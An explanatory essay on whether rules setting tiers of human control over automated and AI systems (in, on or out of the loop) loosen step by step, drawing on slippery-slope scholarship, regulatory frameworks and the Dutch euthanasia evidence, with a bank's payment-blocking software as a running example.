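# Whether tiers of human control over AI erode step by step

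## What are tiers of human control, and what would count as their erosion?

A tier of human control is a category in a rule that sets how much a person must do before or while an automated system acts. Armed forces, aviation authorities, data protection regulators and companies that run AI software all use such categories. In the strictest tier, a person approves each action. In a looser tier, a person only supervises and can intervene, and in the loosest, no person takes part.

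People who defend these rules often point to the tiers as assurance that a human will still decide serious matters, whatever the software does with small ones. Critics expect rule-makers to relax one requirement after another, each time by a little, until the rule permits something that everyone would have rejected at the outset. Both sides are making a claim about how rules change over time, and several of the rules have now gone through enough revisions to check it. But people use "erosion" to describe rewritten definitions, bored reviewers and sensible updates, so the term needs a definition first.

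### One payments system in three tiers

The names of the tiers come from control engineering, where a loop is the cycle in which a system takes a reading, chooses an action, carries it out and takes a new reading. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) found the phrase "in the loop" in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, in which M. J. Pedelty split control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without one.

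Bank software that flags suspicious payments and can block them illustrates three tiers of human control. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. The software flags a £900 transfer to an unfamiliar account and proposes a block, which takes effect only if an analyst approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The software blocks the transfer at once, and an analyst sees the block on screen and can lift it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without anyone approving or supervising the action. The customer may ring two days later and persuade someone to undo the block, but that is complaint handling, because nobody was watching when the software acted.

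Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, drew the same distinctions for robotic weapons, separating those that need a human command, those that a human supervises and can override, and those that run with no human input. The middle category had entered military planning a few years earlier. The U.S. Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) forecast, in a passage quoted by the magazine Computerwoche, that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring certain decisions, rather than in it. Some officials have argued openly for that move. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US command responsible for North America, who told senators in February 2020 that the military had to go from "in" to "on" the loop to act at "the speed of relevance", while leaving people the decisions that raise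 ethical questions.

DiNapoli himself wants the Pentagon to drop these terms, and two of his objections matter for any comparison of rules. First, whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on how you define the process. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Similarly, a manager at the bank who sets the fraud threshold each month is in the loop for setting policy but out of the loop for each block. Second, the terms set no minimum standard for oversight, so an analyst who approves everything without reading it is still formally in the loop.

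He concludes that "meaningful human control" is a better standard, and perhaps it is for deciding what a weapon may do. The loop terms still work for tracking a rule across its revisions, as long as you first name the action (here, blocking one payment) and separate the analyst's place in the rule from how attentive the analyst is.

### Where graded scales come from

Engineers had a more detailed scale decades earlier. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their sensors and mechanical arms. An operator who has to find and recover an object on the seabed can hand some of the work to a computer, and the paper's ten-level scale describes how much. The levels below follow the form that later writers usually reproduce, with the bank's software as the example.

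| Level | What the computer does | Blocking a payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does it all | An analyst reads the payment list unaided |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows release, hold, block, call the customer |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows hold or block |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends a block, which the analyst may carry out |
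| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The analyst clicks "approve" and the software blocks |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The software blocks after 60 seconds unless the analyst objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The software blocks and sends a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The analyst can look the block up |
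| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it selects the case for reporting | The software reports only blocks it rates as unusual |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The software blocks and reports nothing |

The human is in the loop at level 5 and at the levels below it, where the computer at most advises. At level 6 the human is on the loop. The same is true at level 7 if someone reads the notices as they arrive and can still undo the block. If the notices pile up unread, the human is out of the loop, as at levels 8 to 10. When the analyst is at lunch and doesn't respond, no proposed block goes through at level 5, but every one does at level 6. A drafter can move a system from level 5 to level 6 by replacing "if the analyst approves" with "unless the analyst objects", a change readers can easily miss.

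The ten levels form a single scale, but one level seldom describes a whole system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. The bank's software might collect transaction data and compute a fraud score with no human help, leave the choice to an analyst, and then execute the block automatically. "Level 5" would describe only the decision step of that system.

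Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to guide decisions about what to automate and how far. Their main criterion was how automation affects the performance of the human who remains, since it changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Their secondary criteria were the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action.

The four functions also show where control can weaken while the decision step stays the same. Suppose the analyst used to see every large payment and now sees only those that the software has flagged. The approval requirement is intact, but the analyst can no longer catch a fraud that the software missed. This change falls outside a rule that regulates only the approval step.

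Graded scales soon appeared in official guidance. *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, lists levels of automation from high to low in a table. The Pentagon now has three categories for weapons, and the engineering association SAE International has numbered levels for driving.

### Why rule-makers use tiers

The usual argument against a regulator requiring human approval for everything is that human attention is scarce. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority makes this argument about AI agents, meaning software that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks over many steps. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) says that continuous human oversight of all such work "becomes impractical at scale", so organisations should choose the checkpoints where a person must approve. The European Data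 Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, reasons similarly about automated decisions. It calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high, and accepts lighter approaches where the risk is lower (EDPS, 2026).

A tier turns this reasoning into specific duties, such as tests, approvals, staffing or records, so everyone knows what is required of them once a system is categorized. In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a Singapore software company, put an agent in charge of its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went into a tier where the agent acts once the user confirms, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample of its actions. For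 another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, which a qualified engineer must approve before it runs. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes, though Dayos plans to reconsider some of those as safeguards improve and are shown to work in real use.

Whether a human can realistically review each step is an awkward criterion, because a company could use it to justify opposite decisions. As requests multiply and review becomes less realistic, the company could cite that as a reason to keep the agent away from the task or to let it run alone.

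IMDA's general scheme has four levels of human involvement. In one of the middle two, the agent needs approval at "significant steps", such as making a payment. In the next, it needs approval only at "critical steps or failures", such as making a payment above a preset amount. An organisation can therefore move from one level to the other by changing how it describes the steps that need approval and setting a payment threshold. Such schemes also change quickly. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a release from the country's digital ministry, announced the first version on 22 January 2026, and IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

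Suppose the bank writes a rule with three tiers. For payments above £1,000, an analyst must approve each block and record a reason. Between £100 and £1,000, the software may block payments by itself while an analyst watches a live screen. Below £100, it blocks payments alone, and the bank audits a sample every quarter. The strictest tier costs the most to staff, so managers always have a reason to want fewer payments in it.

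### Three forms of erosion

Erosion is a series of steps towards less human control, in which earlier steps make later ones more likely and the end point is one that the rule's makers would have refused at the start. It can take three forms, only one of which is visible in the rule's wording.

Boundary change is erosion in which someone changes the written rule by redrawing a definition, adding an exception or dropping a requirement. The bank might raise its limit from £1,000 to £5,000. Less visibly, it might decide that a "temporary hold" of up to 72 hours does not count as a block. The wording of the duty to approve every block above £1,000 would not change, but a tenant's rent could be frozen for three days without a person looking at it.

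Migration is erosion in which systems or tasks move to a looser tier while the written rules stay the same. For example, an insurer switches from collecting £1,200 once a year to collecting £100 a month, and other companies do the same. Payments that once needed an analyst's approval now fall under the live screen, although the bank hasn't changed its rules. Detecting migration requires counting the share of all blocks that falls in each tier every year.

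A system can move between tiers because its tier often depends on how people use it as well as on what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The drone can run a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator makes the final decision on whether to engage a target, which puts the human in the loop. Because this practice is stricter than the technology requires, a new operating procedure could move the drone to a looser tier with no change to the machine or the official definitions. The article adds that contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, so a maker's label is weak evidence of the tier in which a system runs.

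Hollowing is erosion in practice, where the human keeps the role on paper but no longer exercises judgment. If the bank's software goes from raising 40 alerts in an eight-hour shift to raising 2,000, the analyst's time for each alert falls from twelve minutes to about fourteen seconds, and the sensible way to get through the queue is to click "approve".

In 2012, Human Rights Watch used the term "fully autonomous weapon" to include weapons with a human on the loop if supervision was so limited that the human was in effect out of the loop. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) applies the same reasoning to decisions about people. If an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. Its example is the police force in Durham, England, which in 2017 deployed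 a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. Their review might be an example of a hollow tier. To show that it had eroded, one would also need evidence that officers had once used more judgment of their own, because the review could have been nominal from the start.

It is hard to measure whether reviewers are exercising judgment. IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take, because few rejections and short review times may be signs of rubber-stamping. But they may also mean that the system works well. If the bank's software is wrong in 5 of every 1,000 proposed blocks, an analyst who makes no mistakes overrides 0.5% of them, which is hard to distinguish on a chart from the 0% of an analyst who approves everything without checking. The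 bank would learn more by adding proposed blocks on payments it knows to be innocent and counting how many of them the analyst rejects.

### Five questions for a rule with a history

Weapons, cars, aircraft, automated decisions about people and AI agents have very different rules, but the same questions apply to each:

1. Did the text or the practice move towards less human control?
2. Would today's rule have met refusal if someone had proposed it at the start?
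3. Is there a nameable mechanism by which the earlier step helped cause the later one?
4. Was there new safety evidence proportionate to the step?
5. Has anything moved back?

Movement is the easiest of these to establish, but alone it proves little. A rule may loosen because the system has improved. The bank might require approval for every block in the year it installs the software, when nobody knows how often the software is wrong, and drop the requirement for small payments after three years of good results. Human control would then have decreased without anything going wrong. The original requirement may have existed only because of that early ignorance, which the three years removed. Keeping it would also leave analysts less time for £20,000 payments, because they would spend their day on £20 ones.

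Evidence about whether the original rule-makers would have refused today's rule is indirect, because the question is hypothetical. The best evidence is a record from the time, such as a proposal that a committee voted down, an assurance that a minister gave to get the first version passed, or a consultation response that identified the present rule as the outcome to avoid. The reason for the refusal matters as much as the refusal. If the rule-makers objected because they did not know the error rate, later data could resolve their objection. But if they objected because a customer is owed a human decision before the bank freezes the rent, the bank cannot resolve that objection by citing an excellent error rate when it later freezes rents automatically.

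A claim of erosion needs a mechanism because one step can follow another without being caused by it. Suppose the bank raises its limit to £5,000 one year and to £20,000 the next. The first rise may have helped cause the second, for example because the bank dismissed half its analysts after the first and no longer had enough staff to apply the old rule. Or falling software prices may have caused both rises, in which case refusing the first would not have prevented the second. Legal scholars who study slippery slopes have described several mechanisms by which one step leads to the next, and anyone who claims erosion should be able to identify one of these or something equally specific.

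The bank can partly calculate how much evidence is proportionate. Suppose it will give up human approval if no more than one block in a hundred is wrongful. If the software makes *n* independent proposals and all are correct, the highest error rate compatible with that record at 95% confidence is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which is roughly 3/*n*. So the bank needs about 300 correct proposals in a row. A run of 30 rules out only error rates above about one in ten. The record must also cover the kind of payments the software will handle without approval. Three hundred correct blocks of £50 payments are weak evidence of how it will handle £5,000 payments, which fraudsters approach differently and where a mistake harms the customer more. And the bank must score the software's proposals as they stood before the analysts corrected them, because the final outcomes also reflect those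 corrections, which will stop when the bank gives up approval.

A return to more human control is evidence against a one-way slide. If the bank raises its limit to £5,000, finds a cluster of wrongful blocks and returns to £1,000, the earlier step did not lock in later ones. The absence of such reversals is weaker evidence of a slide than it looks, because nobody has a reason to reverse a loosening that caused no trouble. A better test would be how the rule-maker responded to a loosening that did cause trouble.

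The hardest histories to classify are those in which learning drives each step. The bank lets the software block small payments, the trial produces data that justify a higher limit, and the higher limit produces more data. Each step made the next more likely, and the risk committee would have refused the end point at the start. This meets the bare definition of erosion, but most people would say it is how a careful institution ought to behave. Whether to count it as erosion depends on how good the evidence was and why the committee would have refused. If the committee was waiting for such results, and they were good enough to justify each step, the bank has learned something. The same sequence of limits would count as erosion if the trial had merely got everyone used to the idea.

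## How does one legal step make the next one more likely?

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the American law professor Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision A, which you might find appealing, materially raises the probability that other people will bring about a decision B, which you oppose. Those people may be voters, legislators or judges, and they have their own opinions about where to stop. Volokh accepts the common reply that sensible people can tell the first step from the last, but thinks it doesn't defeat the argument. Before supporting A, you need to know whether those other people will draw the line between A and B, even if you would draw it there yourself. For example, a bank can let software block £20 payments by itself and still require an analyst to approve a block on somebody's rent. The two cases plainly differ, but someone who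 supports automating the first still needs to know whether others will keep the analyst for the second.

The definition requires a causal path from A to B, but B doesn't have to follow logically from A or be a bigger version of it, and the change can come in one jump. B doesn't even have to become likely. If a pilot scheme raises the chance of a full scheme from 10% to 30%, someone who opposes the full scheme has a reason to worry about the pilot, even though the full scheme probably won't happen. Volokh's article is mostly a catalogue of these causal paths, illustrated with American disputes over guns, drugs, speech and schools.

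### How plain cameras lead to face recognition

Suppose a legislature is considering putting video cameras on street lamps to deter and solve street crime. Under a modest plan, the police would record over the tapes every day and not use face recognition. Under a more ambitious plan, they would keep the tapes permanently and run face recognition on them.

If cameras were free, 20% of Volokh's imaginary public would oppose any cameras, another 20% would want only the modest plan, and 60% would want the ambitious plan. But 30% of the people who like either plan think the price is too high, which creates four groups of voters. A proposal needs 55% to pass, because real legislatures have checks such as a second chamber and an executive signature.

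| Group | Share | Install plain cameras | Add face recognition to existing cameras | Install cameras with face recognition at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents: no cameras, either on principle (20%) or because plain ones cost too much (6%) | 26% | No | No | No |
| Savers: cameras cost too much, but if they are there, use them fully | 18% | No | Yes | No |
| Moderates: plain cameras and nothing more | 14% | Yes | No | No |
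| Enthusiasts: as much surveillance as possible | 42% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **In favour** | | **56%** | **60%** | **42%** |

A proposal to go directly to face recognition fails with 42% of the vote. Plain cameras pass with 56%, because the moderates join the enthusiasts. A few years later, somebody proposes adding face recognition to the existing cameras at no extra cost, and it passes with 60%.

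The savers switch sides. They voted against cameras to save money, but once the money is spent, they would rather have the most surveillance it can buy. They haven't changed their minds about privacy. They have a multi-peaked preference, which means they like both extremes better than the middle option. The moderates, who make up 14% of voters, haven't changed their views either, but their votes put up the cameras and they end up with the outcome they like least. The decision can't be reversed, because only the opponents and the moderates, 40% together, would now vote to take the cameras down.

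The same sequence occurs at any threshold above 42% and up to 56%, including a simple majority, so the exact choice of 55% matters little. Above 56%, the cameras never go up, so a stricter voting rule would protect the moderates but also deny them the plan they wanted. The number of savers matters much more. With 42% enthusiasts and a 55% threshold, the second vote succeeds only if at least 13% of the public are savers. Volokh invented his figures, so the example shows that a slide can happen under plausible conditions, but not how often it does.

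### Why the middle option is hard to keep

The savers respond to money already spent on the first step. Volokh finds the same pattern in gun registration. Without a register, a government that wants to confiscate guns would have to search every home, which is expensive, unpopular and, in the United States, unconstitutional. With a register, the police would know which homes to search, and a judge might accept an entry in it as grounds for a warrant. Confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, though Volokh concedes that nobody can be sure the registers helped cause it.

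Experience also makes the next step easier. When a government runs a modest programme for some years and fixes its early mistakes, some voters become confident that it could run a larger one. People who favour the larger programme will call this learning, and they will be right. But people who supported only the modest programme have helped build confidence in one they did not support. Volokh's point is that both descriptions can be true of the same events, which makes it hard to tell learning from sliding by looking at the mechanism alone.

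The middle option can also be unstable because people dislike leaving a law unenforced, a mechanism called the enforcement need slope. Volokh imagines a place where marijuana is legal and voters can choose between no ban, a ban with light enforcement, and a ban with intrusive searches and heavy penalties. If the strict ban is proposed first, it gets 50% and fails. A lenient ban gets 60% and passes. People then flout it, and 20% of the voters, who never wanted a ban, decide that open contempt for the law is worse than strict enforcement. With their votes, the strict version passes with 60%.

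One legal step can also lead to the next because stopping there seems unfair. Suppose a state that funds only public schools starts offering vouchers for secular private schools, but not religious ones. Some voters who would have preferred no vouchers think it discriminatory to exclude religious schools once vouchers exist, so they vote to include them. If voters split as they do over marijuana, universal vouchers would fail as a single proposal but pass in two steps. Courts can also force the second step themselves if they hold that the state must treat both kinds of school alike.

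An equality slope often comes with an administration cost slope, where the boundary is too much trouble to apply. The US Supreme Court once protected political advocacy more firmly than entertainment. It extended the protection to entertainment in *Winters v. New York* (1948), and later to sexual material, partly because judges found it hard to say where political speech ended. The Court also came within one vote of abandoning its exception for obscenity, in part because the test was so hard to administer. Volokh takes no side on whether these extensions were good. In each case, the people who had to apply the line found it unfair or unworkable.

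### Changed minds and small steps

In all of these examples, people keep the preferences they started with. The more familiar idea is that the first step changes what people think. Volokh explains this as a reasonable shortcut. Most people have no time to work out whether a given police power is proper, so they treat its legality as evidence that it is proper.

His example begins with *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), in which the Supreme Court let the police collect, without a warrant, the numbers a person had dialled. In 2001 Congress debated whether to allow similar tracking of email addresses and web pages. Supporters said this was the same thing on the internet, while opponents said a list of web pages reveals much more than a list of phone numbers. Hardly anyone asked whether the 1979 decision had been right. People still remembered that the Court had allowed the practice, but they had forgotten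 one of its reasons, which did not apply to the internet: phone users know the company records their calls for billing.

*Baker v. State* (1999) is better evidence than most because the court itself cited the earlier legal steps. Vermont's supreme court held that the state had to give same-sex couples most or all of the rights of married couples. Vermont had argued that the law could reasonably favour opposite-sex parents. The court replied that the legislature had already allowed same-sex couples to adopt, and it also cited laws against discrimination and hate crimes. People had dismissed such predictions before, and one critic called it "arrant nonsense" to suggest that hate crime laws could lead to same-sex marriage. Volokh notes that the court might have ruled the same way without those laws, and that many people welcome the result.

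He expects attitudes to shift most easily where few people have strong views, where the public trusts the institution that took the first step, and where the subject seems to need expertise. Rules on automated systems often meet these conditions. A voter with firm opinions about guns is unlikely to have any about how many seconds an operator should have to veto a machine's decision.

A first step can also make the next one look moderate. In one experiment that Volokh describes, half the people choosing between a cheap camera and a mid-range one picked the mid-range model. When the researchers added an expensive model, people who chose one of the original two preferred the mid-range camera by more than two and a half to one. Other researchers have found the same effect in mock juries. Suppose a state bans small, cheap handguns. A total handgun ban, previously the most extreme option under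 discussion, may now sit between the existing ban and a ban on all firearms, and some voters will like it more because it is in the middle.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from the first step, which Volokh calls the erroneous evaluation slope. For example, crime might fall after a legislature passes a gun law because the population has aged, but voters might credit the law and conclude that a stricter one would reduce crime further. The risk grows when the first step's benefits are easier to count than its harms, or when the people who backed it also judge its results. Volokh suggests that people who fear the next step should insist on a sound method of evaluation while the first is still under debate, because the other side needs their votes then.

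Small change tolerance, the tendency to let a small step pass without scrutiny, does not require people to learn anything from earlier steps. If a legislator proposes banning .50-calibre rifles, which few people own, most voters won't care much either way, and those who object risk looking like extremists. Journalists are much more interested in the first step of a series than in the sixth or seventh. Similarly, if earlier courts have imposed liability in four closely related situations, judges tend to accept a similar fifth and save their scepticism for a case that looks unusual. A series of decisions can therefore reach a point that nobody would have accepted in one step.

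It is less clear whether this happens often. Barbara Fass, the mayor of Stockton, California, who supported a ban on assault weapons, told a television reporter that gun control had to proceed one step at a time. She thought her opponents feared that people would notice the changes too late. Volokh quotes her and asks whether she was right about the public. He also acknowledges that people sometimes resist a series of small changes more than they would have resisted a single large one.

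### Changed power

The first step may also change who has influence over the second. If Congress legalised marijuana sales but banned advertising, a large industry would come into the open, with employees, customers and money to spend on lobbying against the advertising ban. Volokh gives a numerical example about guns. Half of voters own guns, and 20% of them support a total handgun ban, compared with 75% of non-owners. Overall support is 47.5%, so the ban fails. The legislature then requires a long and costly safety course for new buyers, which many existing owners accept because it doesn't affect them. Over time fewer people take up guns, and owners fall to 40% of the electorate. Support for the ban is now 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 75% = 53%, although opinion within each group hasn't changed.

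Political momentum depends on how strong a movement looks. Legislators can only guess how much opposing a lobby will hurt them, so they use its last defeat to judge its strength. When the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a handgun control measure, in 1991, Charles Schumer, then a congressman, announced that the gun lobby's "stranglehold" on Congress had broken. A newspaper at once called for higher fees and closer monitoring of dealers. According to one history of Prohibition, New York's repeal of its state prohibition law in 1923 similarly convinced opponents of the national ban that they could beat a movement they had thought invincible.

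### When slides are unlikely

Volokh doesn't think first steps usually lead to disaster. He would expect few slides if voters and legislators were fully rational, had unlimited time for politics and had single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked when people like an option less the further it is from their favourite, so people at either extreme prefer the middle to the opposite extreme. Suppose 30% of voters want no cameras, 40% want plain cameras and 30% want face recognition. The moderates and the enthusiasts approve plain cameras with 70% of the vote. When the enthusiasts later propose face recognition, the moderates join the people who never wanted cameras, and 70% vote against it. Volokh calls this a sensible first approximation of politics.

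So a person who predicts a slide should say which condition fails. If the prediction depends on savers, a survey could show that there are too few of them. If it depends on inattention, the prediction is weaker when an advocacy group publicises every amendment.

Refusing the first step can also do harm. If enough moderates fear that plain cameras will lead to face recognition, the cameras fail even when most people think they are a good idea. Volokh calls this loss the slippery slope inefficiency. A constitutional right or another commitment against the later step can make the first one safe to adopt. In a note to the full version of the article, Volokh adds that refusal can bring about the feared result if voters tire of what they see as obstinacy and demand the whole programme at once.

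### When one official decides

Volokh wrote about legislatures and courts. He thought much of his analysis might apply to administrative and executive decisions, but he did not examine them closely. Most rules on automated systems are decisions of that kind, issued by a ministry, a regulator or a company. Sometimes one senior official can change an internal directive by signing a new version.

Suppose a single police commissioner decides about the street cameras. If she is an enthusiast, she orders cameras with face recognition on her first day, because she doesn't need an intermediate step to build a coalition. If she is a moderate, she installs plain cameras and stops there, because no saver can outvote her. As long as the same person decides, with the same preferences and the same costs, the first step doesn't make the next one more likely.

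But commissioners retire, so suppose that each new one has the views of a person drawn at random from Volokh's public. A commissioner who inherits a city without cameras has a 42% chance of choosing face recognition, because only an enthusiast would choose it. If her predecessor was a moderate who installed plain cameras, the chance rises to 60%, because a saver would now choose it too. The moderate's decision has materially raised the chance of an outcome the moderate opposed, so it meets Volokh's definition even though nobody voted.

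Having no threshold also makes a change easier to reverse. In the legislature, the 40% who regret face recognition can't repeal it. If a single commissioner decides, there is a 40% chance that the next one shares their regret and reverses at least part of the change. Administrative rules should therefore be easier than legislation both to loosen and to tighten. If such a rule loosens several times under different leaders and never tightens, ease of amendment can't fully explain this. One possibility is that the steps cost more to undo than to take. A bank that dismissed half its analysts after raising the limit for automatic blocks would have to hire and train new ones to lower it again.

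Some of Volokh's other mechanisms also change in strength when nobody votes on a rule. Political momentum and the size of voting blocs matter less, although companies that sell the systems can still lobby the office that writes the rule. Small change tolerance probably matters more, because journalists who ignore the latest in a series of bills are even less likely to read the latest revision of an internal directive. Erroneous evaluation is also a greater danger, because the office that introduced the first step often collects and interprets the data on it. In this respect, regulators that must publish proposals and answer comments are closer to a legislature than a ministry that reissues its own instructions.

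### Slopes built from reasons

A commissioner may also talk herself into the next step, without a successor taking over. Frederick Schauer's *Slippery Slopes* (1985), which Volokh calls the leading law review article on the subject, allows for this possibility. Schauer compares people who draft legal principles to smokers who are trying to quit and keep no cigarettes in the house. These drafters know that in a weaker moment they might be unable or unwilling to apply a distinction they now see clearly, so they avoid relying on it.

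Schauer's article deals mainly with judges, and it offers a reason why lawyers use slope arguments so often. Lewis (2007), in *The Empirical Slippery Slope from Voluntary to Non-Voluntary Euthanasia*, quotes his observation that legal decision-makers have to think about the people who will interpret today's decision tomorrow. A court's ruling binds or at least guides later courts, so the judge writing it has to consider how a less careful reader will use it. Schauer also points out that refusing an exception may set a dangerous precedent, just as granting one can. He thinks exaggerated claims have allowed sophisticated readers to sneer at all slope arguments, including the sound ones.

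Volokh counts any causal path, but Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, focus on justification. Officials, judges and legislators normally have to give reasons for what they do, so Rizzo and Whitman treat slippery slopes mainly as "slopes of arguments". Such a slope has an acceptable first argument and decision, a later argument and decision that are clearly unacceptable (Schauer's "danger case"), and a process by which accepting the first makes people more likely to accept the later one.

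Their main illustration is *Collin v. Smith*, about a Nazi group that wanted to march in Skokie, Illinois. A federal appeals court struck down the village's ban on displays that promoted racial or religious hatred. The court reasoned that if psychic trauma to the audience could justify a ban, then so could anger, then unrest, and then mere dispute, until little remained of free speech.

The prediction depends on which cases later judges will regard as similar. Rizzo and Whitman stress that similarity always depends on a theory of what matters. An orange is like a banana because both are fruit, and a banana is like a cigar because they have similar shapes, but an orange is not like a cigar. A slide becomes possible when people move along such a chain without noticing that the standard of comparison has changed.

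This suggests reading a rule's history by looking at the reasons officials gave for each step. Suppose a bank lets software block payments under £100 because a mistake about £50 does little harm. That reason doesn't justify letting the software block somebody's rent. If the bank instead says that the software makes fewer mistakes than the analysts, the reason applies to payments of every size, and the £100 limit begins to look arbitrary. The rule is much more likely to loosen in the second case, even though its wording is the same.

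### What sceptics say

Rizzo and Whitman describe three objections an economist might raise, one of which is that slope arguments treat future decision-makers as automata, when they can simply refuse a later step if it is bad. Volokh has a good answer, which is that different people will decide later, and they may not think the step is bad. The savers, for example, are not acting as automata, since they get what they want.

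Another objection is that a rational person who foresees a bad result should count it against the first step, which would then no longer be tempting. This is correct, but it is also what a slope argument is meant to get people to do. The objection fails when people don't foresee the result, or when those who take the first step are content with where it leads.

The remaining objection is harder to answer. If people accept the final step when they reach it, it must look good to them then, and it isn't obvious why the judgment of people facing the first step should prevail over theirs. Those who reach the final step may know more because they have lived with the intermediate steps, or they may merely have become used to them. The objection therefore can't settle any particular case, but it is a further reason to ask why the people facing the first step would have refused the final one.

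Enoch (2001), in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments*, argues that people ought not to use slippery slope arguments at all. He says these arguments rely on people being imperfect at making distinctions and acting on them. But if so, people will also be bad at distinguishing good slope arguments from bad ones, and once they accept a few good ones they will accept bad ones too. A Delaware court warned as early as 1837 that such reasoning could "break down every useful institution of man".

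Enoch's argument has two weaknesses. It is itself a slope argument, so anyone persuaded by it has some reason to distrust it. It also fits only some of Volokh's mechanisms. Small change tolerance and the pull of precedent do rely on people losing sight of a distinction. But the savers in the camera example see the difference between plain cameras and face recognition, and the voters who want religious schools to get vouchers see the relevant distinction in their case too. Still, Enoch is right that a bare appeal to human weakness can support almost any prediction. Volokh also thinks that "this starts us down the slippery slope" deserves its bad reputation when the speaker can't explain how one step would lead to the next.

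### How to test a claimed slide

Even if one legal step could plausibly lead to another, we still need evidence that this has happened, and such evidence is hard to get. Rizzo and Whitman point out that if a warning persuades people to refuse the first step, the predicted slide never occurs and nobody learns whether the warning was accurate. If people take the first step and the later one follows, they can easily assume that the first caused it. They can also make the opposite mistake. On his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh notes that once a law is in force, people tend to assume that powerful social forces made it inevitable, when an earlier decision may have changed the course of events.

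The debate over euthanasia in the Netherlands shows what it takes to test whether one legal step makes the next more likely. Opponents of legalisation have long argued that if doctors may end the lives of patients who ask for it, they will eventually do the same to patients who have not asked. Canada's Supreme Court relied on this claim in 1993 when it upheld the ban on assisted suicide, citing a "worrisome trend" in the Netherlands without giving sources. The US Supreme Court used a similar argument in 1997. Critics often pointed to a Dutch survey from 1990, which found that in one year doctors had ended about a thousand patients' lives without an explicit request.

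According to Lewis, a legal scholar at King's College London, such figures would prove a slide only if ending life without a request had become more common after legalisation, and legalisation had caused the increase. It would also help to know whether the practice is more common in the Netherlands than in countries that kept their bans.

Euthanasia became effectively legal in the Netherlands in 1984, but the first national survey took place in 1990, so the data cannot show what happened immediately after legalisation. The share of all deaths in which a doctor ended life without an explicit request was 0.8% in 1990 and 0.7% in both 1995 and 2001. These stable figures count against a continuing slide, because the rate should have risen if legalisation had been gradually wearing down doctors' inhibitions. But they are equally compatible with a jump, no change or a fall between 1984 and 1990.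 One critic, John Keown, inferred an increase because a permitted practice is harder to police than a forbidden one, while Jocelyn Downie took the steady rate to show that there was no slope. Lewis rejects both inferences because neither writer had a figure from before legalisation.

Even a clear rise would not have settled the second point. Dutch attitudes might have changed first and caused both the legalisation and the new behaviour. Or the public debate that came with legalisation might have led people to change their views after careful thought. Critics of the law would dislike that change but could hardly call it an accident.

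Comparing countries is no more decisive. In a European survey from 2001 and 2002, the rate was 0.06% in Italy, 0.23% in Sweden, 0.60% in the Netherlands, 0.67% in Denmark and 1.5% in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, which had not yet legalised euthanasia. An Australian survey from the 1990s had found 3.5%, though its method inflated the figure. Supporters of legalisation used the Australian and Belgian results to argue that bans drive the practice underground and make it worse. Lewis answers that the low rates in Sweden, Italy and Britain, which also had bans, make this doubtful. Countries also differ in medical culture, and doctors may not admit to a crime even in an anonymous survey.

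A 1998 survey in Flanders had put the rate at 3.2%, so it fell by about half in three or four years with no change in the law. If Belgium had legalised euthanasia in 2000, supporters could have wrongly credited the law with the fall.

The categories are also a problem. More than half of the Dutch cases in the 1990 survey involved some earlier discussion with the patient or a wish the patient had once expressed, and in most of them the doctor had used only morphine or a similar drug. John Griffiths, a scholar of Dutch euthanasia law quoted by Lewis, argues that doctors have considerable freedom to describe the same act as pain relief or as ending a life. When the law changes, they may describe it differently, so the number of cases in a category can rise even though doctors are doing what they always did.

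Lewis concluded that the Dutch evidence did not show that legalisation had increased the rate of ending life without a request, but she did not rule out such an effect. She thought the best evidence would be a marked shift in the rate within a short period around a change in the law. In 2007 she looked to Belgium for such evidence, because researchers there had surveyed doctors before legalisation and could repeat the survey afterwards.

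Rules on human control of automated systems are easier to test in one respect, because their texts are dated and anyone can compare the first version with the latest. Changes in practice are harder to test. If nobody recorded how often reviewers disagreed with a system in its first year, a low rate of disagreement in its tenth has no earlier figure to compare it with, like the Dutch figure for 1990. And if a revision changes what counts as approval, the number of approvals before and after it may not be comparable.

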